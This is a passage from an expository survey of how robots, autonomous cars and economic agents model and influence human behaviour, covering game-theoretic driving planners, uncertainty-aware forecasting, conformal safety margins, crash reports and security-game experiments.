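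∂u_H*/∂u_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ × ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

Suppose a driver travelling at speed v wants to go 30 m/s but also wants to match the speed r of the car ahead, so that R_H = −(v − 30)² − 3(v − r)². The two second derivatives are −8 and 6, so the formula gives 0.75, which means the driver will slow down by 0.75 m/s for every 1 m/s that the car ahead slows down.

*Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) sets out the method's assumptions. The researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to learn a single reward function, R_H, in advance from people driving in a simulator, and apply it to every driver. The car plans only a short time ahead and replans after each step. The method assumes that the driver knows the car's plan for that short period and treats it as fixed.

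In a poster by Sadigh and colleagues, a car that treated the other driver as a moving obstacle merged behind that driver. With the best-response model, it merged ahead because it predicted that the driver would brake. At a four-way stop, the researchers gave the car a higher reward if the other driver went first. The car backed up slightly, which made it safer for the driver to go, although nobody had programmed this as a signal.

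Ten people then drove against the car in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the car was rewarded for travelling fast and avoiding collisions. In the other conditions, the researchers added a reward for a particular effect on the driver:

| Effect rewarded | What the car did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| Driver slows down | Merged in front of them | Drove significantly more slowly |
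| Driver moves left or right | Blocked two lanes | Moved significantly further to the intended side |
| Driver crosses first | Backed up slightly | Went first significantly more often |

This is good evidence that people's reactions are predictable enough for a car to use in planning, at least in three prepared scenes. It isn't evidence that such cars are safer, because the car succeeded if it changed what the driver did. Sadigh also notes that the simulator was simple, the planning horizon was short, and it isn't clear how to extend the model to several drivers who react to one another.

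*Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles* (Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues, 2024) examined how people react to brief changes in an automated car's speed. In a simulator, 19 people made 3,800 left turns across the path of an oncoming automated car that had the right of way. In some trials, the car slowed by 4 m/s over one second and then returned to its original speed over the next. In others, it sped up by 4 m/s and then slowed again. Either manoeuvre changed its arrival time by only about a quarter of a second, so a driver who knew the car's whole plan should have responded slightly, and about equally, to both.

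In fact, the brief slowing raised the odds that people would turn first by about 65%, which would raise a 50% chance to 62%. The brief speeding up had no detectable effect. Drivers typically decide on such a turn in about 0.6 seconds, so many would have decided before the car returned to its original speed. This helps explain why slowing had an effect, but it doesn't explain the result for speeding up. A planner that assumed a perfect best response would not have predicted this difference.

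### When people try to influence the car

Real drivers sometimes try to change the car's plan, which a driver who treats that plan as fixed would never do. Suppose the car plans to merge in two seconds. If the driver behind holds their speed, the car merges and they lose 3 seconds by braking. They can instead close the gap now, which is as bad for them as losing 1 second. A driver who thought the car would merge regardless would hold their speed, because closing the gap would cause a crash. A driver who realizes that the car will give up if the gap closes is better off closing it.

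The best-response model predicts an easy merge in both cases. A full dynamic game can distinguish them, because each side chooses a rule for what to do in every situation that might arise. The value of a situation x to each side is

V_R(x) = r_R(x, u_R, u_H) + V_R(x′) for the car

V_H(x) = r_H(x, u_R, u_H) + V_H(x′) for the driver

where x′ is the next situation, and each side picks the action with the highest value to itself, given the other's. As in the pursuit game, a computer can solve this backwards from the end. At the last step, the car merges only if there is a gap, so one step earlier the driver closes it. The car can then plan for that, for instance by looking for a different gap or by starting while the driver is too far back to close this one.

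With the extra realism, Dragan's objections about computation, multiple equilibria and how people really decide apply again. Sadigh concedes that the best-response model would fail against an adversary, but argues that it is good enough for everyday interactions. That seems right for a driver with no strong reason to resist, but less so for commuters in a queue who want to keep their places.

*Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) simplifies the game by making each side either a leader or a follower. The person and the robot each estimate the other's role from how they move. The robot plans in two stages and allows for both human roles at each, which gives four possible futures. It looks for movements that will persuade the person to take a suitable role, while keeping the probability of safety above a set level. However, each time it replans, the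 robot assumes that the person considers it equally likely to lead or to follow. Someone who has just watched the robot give way for three seconds will probably consider one role more likely than the other.

### A separate forecast for each plan

Recent planners use neural networks to forecast how people will react to each action the robot might take. For example, *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that produces a set of forecasts for everyone nearby, based on the robot's possible movements.

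In driving, forecasting what other road users will do had brought little benefit. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest planners that considered other road users on nuPlan, a simulation benchmark built from recorded traffic, still assumed that everyone else would keep a constant velocity. It gives two reasons. Some networks learn to forecast and plan at the same time, and the two tasks interfere. Other planners choose from a fixed list of routes, which can't grow much because each route needs its own forecast.

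The researchers' own planner, INTERACT, avoids these problems by assuming that drivers react to what a car is evidently trying to do, not to the exact line it takes. It first combines the available lanes with five target speeds and selects a few clearly different plans. A forecasting network then predicts, once for each plan, how everyone else would react. Finally, INTERACT makes random changes to each plan, keeps the best and repeats, looking for the highest value of

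score − λ × average distance from the original plan

The score covers progress, comfort and collision avoidance. The penalty keeps the new plan close to the original, because the forecast may not hold for a very different plan. INTERACT achieved the best results so far on the nuPlan and interPlan benchmarks, with the largest gains in scenes where road users had to negotiate.

The forecasting network generates movements step by step, as Waymo's does, but INTERACT replaces its own car's predicted movements with the planned ones. The simulated drivers therefore react only to what the car has already done, which is more realistic than assuming they know its plan.

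Recorded traffic can still mislead such a network about cause and effect. Human drivers often merge because another driver has waved them in or begun to slow down. A network trained on many such merges may learn that merging makes people brake, and predict this even for a driver who does not intend to make room.

*CARE* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different mismatch, between the movement a planner proposes and the movement the robot makes. A planner may propose moving at 1 m/s, and a safety check may then reduce the speed to 0.3 m/s. People react to the slower movement, so a forecast based on the original proposal is wrong. The robot in the paper carries a load for a person who leads the way. It puts every option through the safety check before it forecasts the person's response.

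In 300 simulated trips on unfamiliar maps, where the person could walk straight on but the robot had to make a detour, CARE completed 98.7%, compared with 97.3% for the next best method. That is 4 failures against 8, a difference that could easily be chance. CARE's stronger results were that it moved more smoothly than that method and needed less than half the computing time.

### Pushing in

A car that can predict when people will brake can also use those predictions to cut in front of them. In the nested optimization, a driver's losses affect the car's choice only if they change what the driver does. If merging ahead saves the car 1 second and delays the driver behind by 4 seconds, the car merges.

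In Sadigh's simulator study, the car slowed drivers down only because the researchers rewarded it for doing so, and it blocked two lanes to push them into a third. A fleet operator could use the same method to clear the road for its own cars.

Pushing in also relies on another driver to prevent a crash, and that driver hasn't agreed to do so and may be looking at a phone. Suppose 1 driver in 1,000 fails to brake. A car that pushes in ten times a day will meet such a driver once every 100 days on average, and a fleet of 4,000 such cars will meet 40 of them a day.

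The obvious reply is that all driving influences other people. Human drivers edge into a lane to ask for space, and a car that never relied on anyone to make room might never merge in heavy traffic. Some influence also helps the person being influenced. The car that backed up at the crossing correctly led the human driver to expect it to wait, and the driver got through first. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, an overview of this line of research, describes the aim as safer outcomes.

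The objection therefore applies to reward functions that ignore what other people lose, and to movements designed to mislead, such as a feint towards a lane the car isn't planning to enter, but not to predicting reactions in itself.

### Courtesy and a way out

One remedy is to penalize the car for inconveniencing others. Zgonnikov and colleagues describe a 2018 proposal by Sun and others to add a courtesy term to the car's objective. A simple version would maximize

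R_R − λ × (what the person loses because of the robot's plan)

With this penalty, the merge that saves the car 1 second and delays the driver by 4 is worth 1 − 4λ, so the car waits if λ is above 0.25. The car still makes a merge that saves it 10 seconds and delays the driver by 1 for any λ below 10. Setting λ = 1 counts both people's time equally. The car has to estimate what the driver would have done otherwise and how much they mind the delay, so errors in its model of the driver lead to errors in the penalty.

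*Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Pandya, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested a form of courtesy in a game where a person and a robot collect diamonds. The robot estimates which diamond the person would choose if left alone, and how each of its own choices would change that. It normally picks the diamond that makes the person most likely to stick with their original choice. If the person's movements don't clearly fit any choice, the robot treats the person as undecided and tries to steer them towards an efficient one.

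In simulation, people changed their first choice in 18% of games with this robot. They did so in 42% of games with a reactive robot, which avoided whichever diamond the person seemed to want, and in 61% with a robot that always took the nearest. The researchers then tested all three robots with 21 real people:

| Robot | Diamonds collected by the team | "I often changed my choice because of the robot" (1 to 5) | Ranked first |
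|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the nearest | 18.9 | 3.7 | 19% |
| Reactive | 15.2 | 1.7 | 33% |
| Courteous, but steers the undecided | 17.1 | 2.7 | 47% |

People liked the courteous robot most, but they reported changing their choices more often with it than with the reactive robot, the opposite of what the simulation had predicted. Teams scored best with the least considerate robot, probably because people could easily predict it and work around it. They collected about 10% fewer diamonds with the courteous robot. The 84 games also included 13 collisions, which were harmless on a screen but would not be with a real robot.

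A virtual-reality study of drivers at intersections, *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), found that people had better experiences with a car that adapted to their behaviour than with one that always or never yielded. As with the diamond game, this is evidence about what people like, and it doesn't show whether adapting to them prevents crashes.

Even a courteous car must be able to abandon the merge in case the other driver doesn't brake. Leung and colleagues' car has a separate safety controller for this purpose. A car can also edge over first and commit only once the other driver begins to slow down. In the earlier merging example, this gave the car a higher average payoff than merging at once or waiting.

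## Detecting when a prediction can no longer be trusted

A self-driving car that pulls out because it predicts another driver will brake has to detect quickly if they don't. One of Google's cars detected this too late on 14 February 2016 in Mountain View, California. According to Google's accident report to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the car had moved to the right of a wide lane to make a turn, but sandbags were in its way. It let some traffic pass, then moved back towards the centre of the lane at under 2 mph and hit the side of a bus travelling at about 15 mph.

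The car had detected the bus, but both the car and its test driver expected the bus to yield. Google accepted some responsibility and changed its software to treat buses as less likely to yield than cars. That fixed one faulty prediction, but there will always be others that nobody has thought to fix.

### Wrong forecasts and misread roads

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any pedestrian crossing. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. Hard braking can stop a car from that speed in about 3 seconds.

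The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the program stopped using her earlier positions to forecast her path. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the lane, while she walked steadily across it. When the software finally detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it waited a second before braking, a delay that Uber had added to avoid reacting to false alarms.

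The Board found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road while looking at a phone, and it also blamed Uber's weak safety procedures. The wrong forecast was therefore only part of what went wrong, but the software had several seconds of evidence against its predictions and did not use it.

Most of the incidents behind California's ban on Waymo freeway driving, which took effect on 11 November 2026, involved cars that misread the road and entered closed lanes, which a better model of people would not necessarily have prevented. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the DMV's reason, "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", and reports that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites recall documents that list eight incidents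 involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, without any collisions or injuries.

The incidents involving police are harder to classify. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) describes a robotaxi that tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them. A human driver would have inferred what the officers wanted, so the car partly failed to understand people, but it mainly failed to recognize an instruction. The same applies to one of the two recalls that followed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) traces it to a collision at a junction, where a robotaxi was following an officer's directions until something briefly obstructed the officer.

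A robot can check a forecast of a person by comparing it with what the person does next. This check could have helped when a bus kept its speed or a woman kept walking, but it can't help with a row of traffic cones, because there is no behavior to compare with a forecast.

### Confidence in the model

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, have the robot make this comparison continuously. In their noisy-rational model, a low rationality coefficient β normally describes an erratic person, but it can also fit a rational person who walks away from every goal on the robot's list because they are heading somewhere the robot doesn't know about. The forecast should be trusted less in either case, so they treat β as the robot's confidence in its own model.

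The robot treats β as unknown and updates its belief about it with Bayes' rule, as it does for goals. Suppose door B is the only goal that the corridor robot knows about. It compares two values: β = 2, at which its model is useful, and β = 0, at which the person steps in any direction with equal probability. It starts 90% confident in β = 2. The person then steps sideways, towards a door that isn't on the list. The model gives that step a probability of 0.12 if β = 2 and 0.33 if β = 0, so the robot's confidence falls to 76%. More sideways steps lower it further and spread out the forecast:

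| Sideways steps seen | Confidence in β = 2 | Next step straight on | Next step sideways | Next step back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 53% | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 28% | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

After three sideways steps, the robot still rates a step straight ahead as most likely. If door A had been on its list and it had started with equal odds on the two doors, it would by now be more than 99% sure the person was going there. By inferring β, the robot can tell that its model is failing, but not what the person is doing instead. Fisac and colleagues suggest estimating β and the goal together where possible, and using a drop in confidence as a cue to re-estimate the rest of the model.

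A robot gives a warning sooner if it starts with less confidence in its prediction. If it started at only 50%, its confidence would drop to 26% after a single sideways step, but it would also lose confidence whenever someone stepped around a puddle.

Confidence must also be able to recover. Between observations, the researchers let the belief drift slowly back towards equal odds, so that older evidence counts for less. They found that about ten values of β were enough, which keeps the calculation fast.

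### The coffee spill

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in a simulation where a small quadcopter had to cross the same space. The quadcopter rejected any plan with more than a 1% chance of a collision. They compared the adaptive quadcopter with two others whose confidence in the model was fixed, one at a high level (β = 10) and one at a very low level (β = 0.05).

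When people walked straight to a goal that the robot knew about, all three robots did about equally well. In another set of walks, people had to go around a coffee spill that wasn't in the robot's model. The adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance, while the other two came closer to people and took longer to reach their goal. In the last set, people visited two known goals and then walked to a third that the robot didn't know about. All three robots kept similar distances, but the adaptive one finished several seconds sooner.

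These results support adapting β over fixing it at either extreme, but a fixed value in between might have done better than either extreme. The recorded people also couldn't react to the quadcopter. The researchers did fly a real quadcopter around a person, but only as a demonstration.

The 1% limit can also allow more than a 1% chance of collision over a whole flight. Calculating that total chance takes too long, so the planner uses the chance at the single most dangerous moment. If ten moments each carry a 1% risk, the true total could be from 1% to 10%, but the planner counts it as 1%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to correct it.

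### An uncertain forecast can make a robot bolder

The robot with low confidence in its model also flew too close to people, possibly because a β near zero describes someone who wanders at random and so doesn't get far.

In the earlier example, the person was 4 m from the robot's path and the robot needed 4 seconds to cross. If the person is heading for door B with β = 2, the chance of a conflict is 0.88. If β = 0, it is under 0.01, because the model treats the person's steps as random and random steps mostly cancel out. So as the sideways steps lower the robot's confidence in its model, its estimate of the risk also falls, from 0.79 at the start to 0.25 after three steps and 0.05 after five. If the robot is allowed to cross when the risk is below 10%, it would then cross, even though the estimate fell only because the model had predicted the person's steps badly. If the person was stepping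 around a spill on the way to door B, they could be in the robot's path 3 seconds later.

A low β spreads the forecast over more directions, but it also makes each distant position less probable. When a robot's confidence in its model is low, it should instead allow for a person walking purposefully in a direction the model didn't predict.

### Several people at once

Earlier versions of the confidence method could handle at most two people in real time. The 2026 version by Lu and colleagues handled up to five. It estimates each person's goal and β together, so the robot can rely on its model more for some goals than for others. With five people and 21 possible goals, the program produced about 11 complete forecasts a second, slightly more than the planner could use. When someone reached a goal and walked off again, the program reset its estimate of where they were going.

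The program combines predictions for different people less cautiously. For each small square of floor, it uses the highest probability for any one person. If two people each have an 8% chance of being in a square, the chance that at least one of them is there can be over 15%, but the program records 8%, which is below its 10% limit. The error grows with the number of people.

### Regions drawn from past errors

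Inferring β requires a formula for how people choose, but conformal prediction needs only a record of past forecast errors, so it works with any predictor, including a neural network.

Suppose a robot has forecast where each of nine people would be one second later. Its errors, from smallest to largest, were 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.60 and 1.10 m. To get a region with an 80% chance of containing a tenth person, it draws a circle around its forecast for that person, with a radius equal to the eighth-smallest error, 0.60 m. If the tenth person is no different from the other nine, their error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, and in eight of those places it is smaller than 0.60 m.

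In general, for n past errors and an acceptable miss rate α, the radius is the kth-smallest error, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

For a 90% guarantee, the robot would use the largest of its nine past errors, 1.10 m, as the radius of the circles. A 95% guarantee would require the tenth-smallest error, so nine errors aren't enough. The robot would need at least 19 past errors for 95%, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%. The guarantee still holds with a poor predictor, but the circles become so large that the robot may have nowhere to go.

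Conformal risk control, a variant of conformal prediction, limits the average size of a loss instead of how often a miss occurs. In the example, a margin of 0.60 m is exceeded once, by 0.50 m, so the average excess over the nine people is about 0.06 m. The full formula adds an allowance for small samples. The method suits safety problems in which a large error is much worse than a small one.

### A margin that changes with the situation

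Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, use this variant to set a robot's safety margin. They start from a rule that limits how fast a robot may approach someone. Let h be the squared distance between them minus 1, in metres, so that h is zero when they are 1 m apart. The robot may take an action only if

rate of change of h + h ≥ λ

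where λ is the safety margin. (Their version includes a small correction for the time between decisions.) Suppose the person is 2 m away, so h = 3. With λ = 0, the two may approach each other at up to 0.75 m/s. With λ = 1, the limit is 0.5 m/s. Among the actions that the rule allows, the robot picks the one closest to what it wanted to do.

The rate at which h changes depends on the person's next movement, which the robot can only predict. Gonzales and colleagues simulated many encounters and compared the predicted value of the rule's left-hand side with its true value. They then chose λ so that, on average, the error exceeded λ by no more than 0.01. They also trained a small neural network to estimate the right λ for the current situation, so that the robot would keep a larger margin from people who were hard to predict.

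They tested this in five simulated crowd scenes, running each 100 times. The simulated people moved according to a model trained on recordings of real pedestrians.

| Method | Runs with a collision | Runs that broke the safety rule | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule with no margin for prediction errors | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| Planner that samples many possible movements | 34.4% | 81.2% | 77.6% |
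| Fixed margin | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Margin that changes with the situation | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% |

The changing margin prevented more than nine-tenths of the collisions that occurred with no margin, though the robot completed moderately fewer trips. With the fixed margin, the robot was so cautious that it missed its goal in two-thirds of runs, and it still collided more often than with the changing margin. When one person and one robot met head-on, however, the fixed margin prevented every collision, while the changing margin allowed two in 100 runs. In those head-on runs, the robot reached its goal only 14 times with the fixed margin, compared with 78 times with the changing margin.

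Gonzales and colleagues aimed for 99% safety but report in an appendix that the robot fell short. They attribute this to the neural network's imperfect estimates of λ, and they warn that the method will perform worse if people behave differently from those in the training data. A 3% collision rate would also be far too high for a real robot, but the comparison with the other methods is still useful.

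### What an average leaves out

Even when a conformal guarantee holds exactly, it holds only on average across the people a robot meets. If one in ten of them is a child, a prediction region that always contains the adults and never contains the children still meets a 90% guarantee. A designer can calibrate separately for children, but only if the robot can recognize them and has enough past prediction errors for them. The same problem arises for any unusual group that the designer didn't think to calibrate for separately.

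Guarantees of this kind also often apply to only one moment. The theorem behind the planner covers a single step of a tenth of a second, but the head-on encounters lasted 8 seconds, or 80 steps. With a 1% chance of breaking the safety rule at each step, the chance of breaking it at least once in an encounter is 55% if the steps are independent, and could be as high as 80% if they are not.

The argument about the ten places in the ranking works only if the next person is like the earlier ones, but the robot's own movement can change how people behave. A robot may have recorded its prediction errors while standing still as people walked past. If it then uses its small circles to drive closer to them, people will dodge and hesitate, and its errors will grow. If every error in the example doubled, the 0.60 m circle would have contained only five of the nine people.

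Recalibrating may not solve the problem. Larger circles make the robot keep its distance, so people walk normally again, the errors shrink, and the robot moves closer again. Gonzales and colleagues' theory allows for forecasts that depend on the robot's actions, but the recordings they used contained no robots, so their tests provide little evidence about such reactions.

Adaptive conformal prediction deals with part of this by adjusting the size of the predicted region. In a simple version that aims for 90% coverage, the robot widens its circle by 9 cm after every miss and narrows it by 1 cm after every success. The size settles only when there are nine successes for each miss, whatever people are doing. But this controls only the long-run miss rate. A robot that makes ten forecasts a second with a 1% miss rate misses 360 times an hour, and those misses could all fall within the same 36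 seconds, likely when someone close to the robot is doing something unexpected.

### Falling back on the worst case

A warning is useful only if the robot can do something safer. When Lu and colleagues' path planner couldn't find a collision-free route in time, the robot kept following its previous route, even though the new forecasts might have been why no route was safe. The researchers suggest adding reachability methods.

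*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) connects the two approaches. A neural network forecasts another driver's steering and acceleration as a bell curve. When the driver does something that the network gave a low probability, the program lowers the confidence level and widens the curve, by a factor of up to 5.8. The program cuts off the ends of the curve to leave a range of possible controls, then uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to find everywhere the driver could be within 3 seconds. Unlike a random walker, a driver in this calculation can hold the most extreme control in that range for the whole time, so lower confidence always enlarges the area that the car must avoid.

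They tested it on two recorded scenes, with a simulated automated car approaching a junction at 21 m/s. In one, another driver made a U-turn from the far right lane. In the other, a driver ran a stop sign while the surrounding cars stayed still.

| Scene | Distance from the stop line when the car detected the danger, with the confidence check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| U-turn | 52.5 m | 10.5 m |
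| Stop sign | 47.8 m | 5.8 m |

Even with emergency braking at 10 m/s², a car needs 22 m to stop from that speed. The car crashed in both scenes without the check and stopped in time with it.

Two scenes are enough to show that the idea works, but not how well. Nakamura and Bansal chose them because the network was likely to fail there, and they tuned the lowest confidence level by hand until the car was safe in both. They don't report how often the check would make a car brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic. The fallback also covers much less than the true worst case. At full confidence, the range covers the middle 7.5% of the forecast for each control, and at the lowest confidence it still covers only about 41% of the original forecast.

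Bajcsy's doctoral thesis, *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), simulates a robot car merging into a roundabout near a human driver. If the car always guards against everything the driver could do, it makes needless evasive manoeuvres and abandons merges that the driver was willing to allow. The car therefore infers how the driver responds to it and shrinks the set of situations it treats as unsafe. If the driver then stops behaving as predicted, the car returns to the full set, which covers everything the driver could do. A version that shrank the set without checking whether the driver still matched the prediction collided.

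But noticing the departure takes time. Bajcsy calculated how soon a robot in a simulated bookstore could learn that its model didn't describe a person. The time ranged from 0.9 to 2.7 seconds, depending on where the person started. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 1.3 to 3.8 m in that time, and someone running at 3 m/s covers up to 8 m.

By the time a robot detects that its prediction has failed, it may be too late for the fallback to keep people safe. Suppose the corridor robot is halfway across, 2 seconds from either side, when a person 5 m away starts to run and will reach it in 1.7 seconds. If the robot switches to worst-case planning at that moment, it will have no safe action. The worst-case rule would have required the person to be at least 6 m away at that point.

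A robot that plans for the worst only after losing confidence in its predictions has no safety guarantee between the moment a person departs from its model and the moment it notices. Fisac and colleagues' method has the same gap because it also relies on what the person has already done. Leung and colleagues' car avoids the gap by running its worst-case controller all the time, whatever it predicts, so it sometimes has to give way to dangers that never appear. Shrinking the worst-case set recovers some of that lost time, but it assumes that people who depart from the model will do so early enough, or far enough away, for the robot to respond.

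This approach also depends on having a safe fallback manoeuvre. The Uber car relied on a human operator, who wasn't watching. Many robots stop, but stalled robotaxis can block emergency crews, and a car that stops on a freeway may be hit from behind. Waymo has not yet found a software remedy for closed freeway lanes that it is ready to rely on. Rivers reports that Waymo is responding to the recall, for now, by keeping all 4,488 of its cars off freeways.

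## Economic AI and the choices of buyers, bidders and players

A program that trades or bargains can usually decline a deal when it is unsure of its predictions, whereas an unsure robot may have no safe action available. But a program that always declined would be useless, so it has to predict what the other side will accept, bid or play. In some games it can do very well without predicting anyone, but in others it loses most of what it could have gained if it ignores how people really behave.

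### Games that need no prediction

A minimax strategy makes a player's worst possible result as good as it can be. In rock-paper-scissors, that means choosing each move at random with probability one third. Anyone who does this breaks even on average against every opponent, including one who knows the strategy. In two-player zero-sum games, a pair of minimax strategies is also a Nash equilibrium, so planning for the worst case and looking for an equilibrium lead to the same strategies.

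Self-play, in which a program learns by playing against copies of itself, took programs past the best humans at chess and Go. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, attribute this success to the fact that in such games an equilibrium player never loses on average and an opponent's mistake can only help.

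A minimax player guards against the worst case but doesn't try to profit from an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move at random with equal probability only breaks even on average against someone who plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter each. Always playing paper would win half the rounds and lose a quarter.

A program that assumes the other player is perfect is protected from that player's mistakes in a zero-sum game, but it largely loses this protection when both sides can gain. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two small games. In the zero-sum game, the program picks a branch where a perfect opponent would hold it to 3 points. The opponent makes a mistake, and the program gets 7. In the other game, the two players share a score. The program picks the branch where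 a perfect partner would earn them both 8 points, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1, the lowest score in the game.

### Ten dollars to divide

Most commerce lies between these two cases, because buyer and seller both gain from a sale but disagree about the price. Economists study this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide $10, and a second accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing.

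The acceptance rates in this table are illustrative:

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer keeps if accepted | Proposer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20% | $9 | $1.80 |
| $3 | 60% | $7 | $4.20 |
| $5 | 98% | $5 | $4.90 |

A proposer that models the responder as selfish and rational expects them to take any money over none, so it offers $1, the worst of the three offers. Pure worst-case reasoning can't choose between offers, because any of them might be refused, leaving the proposer with nothing. The proposer could break the tie by assuming that nobody refuses an even split, but that assumption is a prediction about people.

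Adding noise to the selfish model helps only a little. With a rationality coefficient β of 1 per dollar, the noisy-rational model predicts that a selfish responder accepts $1 with probability 0.73 and $3 with probability 0.95. The proposer would then offer $3, which is better than $1 but still not the best offer. For any positive β, the predicted probability of accepting $1 stays above 50%, because the model leaves out people's dislike of being treated unfairly, which is why they refuse.

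Changing the rules can remove the need to predict. In a sealed auction where the winner pays their own bid, a bidder has to guess what the others will offer. Suppose a painting is worth $100 to the bidder, and a bid of $60 wins 40% of the time, $70 wins 70% and $90 wins 95%. The bidder's average gains are then $16, $21 and $9.50 respectively. If the winner instead pays the second-highest bid, bidding the full $100 is best whatever the others do.

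### Two models of imperfect players

Quantal response is the game-theory form of the noisy-rational model. Each player chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected value), where the expected value depends on what the other players do. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player chooses in this way, given the other players' choice probabilities.

Level-k models assume that people think only a limited number of steps ahead. A level-0 player moves at random, and a player at each higher level gives the best response to the level just below. In the beauty contest game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Random picks average 50, so in a large group a level-1 player picks 33, a level-2 player 22 and a level-3 player 15. In equilibrium everyone picks 0, but a player who picks 0 usually loses because most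 people stop after a few steps.

Level-1 reasoning combines easily with quantal response. In Zhu and colleagues' test of two-by-two games, a model that used both, along with risk aversion, did far better than Nash equilibrium.

### Guards and gates

Security patrols have provided the most direct comparison of modelling people with planning for the worst. In a security game, the defender commits to a probability of guarding each target. The attacker studies these probabilities and then picks a target, without knowing where the guards will be that day.

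Suppose one guard protects two gates. An attacker who finds gate A unguarded gains 6 and costs the defender 2. At gate B, the attacker gains 2 and the defender loses 6. If the guard is there, nobody gains or loses anything. Four ways of planning give these schedules and average losses:

| Schedule | Time at gate A | Loss to a perfectly rational attacker | Loss to a noisy attacker (β = 1) | Loss if the attacker picks the worse gate for the defender |
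|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 25% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Assumes perfect rationality | just under 75% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Assumes quantal response | 47% | 1.06 | 1.23 | 2.82 |
| Limits the cost of mistakes | 50% | 1.00 | 1.24 | 3.00 |

The schedule that assumes perfect rationality makes gate A a very slightly better target than gate B and relies on the attacker noticing the difference. A real attacker would find the gates almost equally attractive and would hit gate B, where the defender loses most, half the time. Under the last schedule, if an attacker loses 1 point by making a mistake, the defender loses at most 1 extra point.

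*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) tested such schedules on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The game had eight gates, modelled on the terminals of Los Angeles airport. For each gate, players saw the chance that one of three guards was there and what they would win or lose by attacking it. One gate had a guard 59% of the time, a reward of 8 and a penalty of 3, so attacking it was worth 1.51 on average.

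At least 80 people faced each schedule. Schedules built on quantal response did significantly better than minimax in all seven sets of payoffs, and better than the perfect-rationality schedule in six. Minimax generally had the best worst case and the most consistent results, which matters if the defender doubts the model of the attacker. If the defender trusts the model, and the payoffs already reflect how bad a successful attack would be, the average result is the better measure.

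An older robust method also did badly. It planned for the worst attack that a sensible attacker might choose and left other targets almost unguarded. One gate offered attackers a reward of 1 and a penalty of 10, so the method guarded it at most 5% of the time, but about 10% of people attacked it.

A better robust method soon reversed the result. Pita, John and colleagues introduced MATCH, the method in the last row of the table, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*. They compared it with quantal response on 104 sets of payoffs, in 8,823 games played by 363 people. Of the 100 new sets, MATCH did significantly better in 42 and quantal response in 6, with no significant difference in the other 52. In 83 of the 100 new sets, a statistical test rejected the quantal model's predictions of where people would attack.

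To check whether they had used the wrong β, the researchers re-estimated it separately for 15 sets of payoffs where MATCH had won. The new values ranged from 0.01 to 1.39. MATCH still won 8 of the 15, and quantal response won none. This was a hard test for quantal response, because it included only sets that MATCH had already won. But if β varies this much between sets of payoffs, a defender can't safely reuse an estimate at a new site.

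The modellers then changed what the attacker was assumed to care about. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the noisy choice but replaced the expected value with a simple weighted sum:

−9.85 × chance of a guard + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty (a negative number)

A perfectly rational gambler would multiply the chance of each outcome by its payoff. According to this formula, people instead react directly to the guards, and 10 percentage points more coverage deters them as much as losing 2.7 points of reward. The new model's predictions passed the statistical test in 51% of Pita and colleagues' 100 sets, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response.

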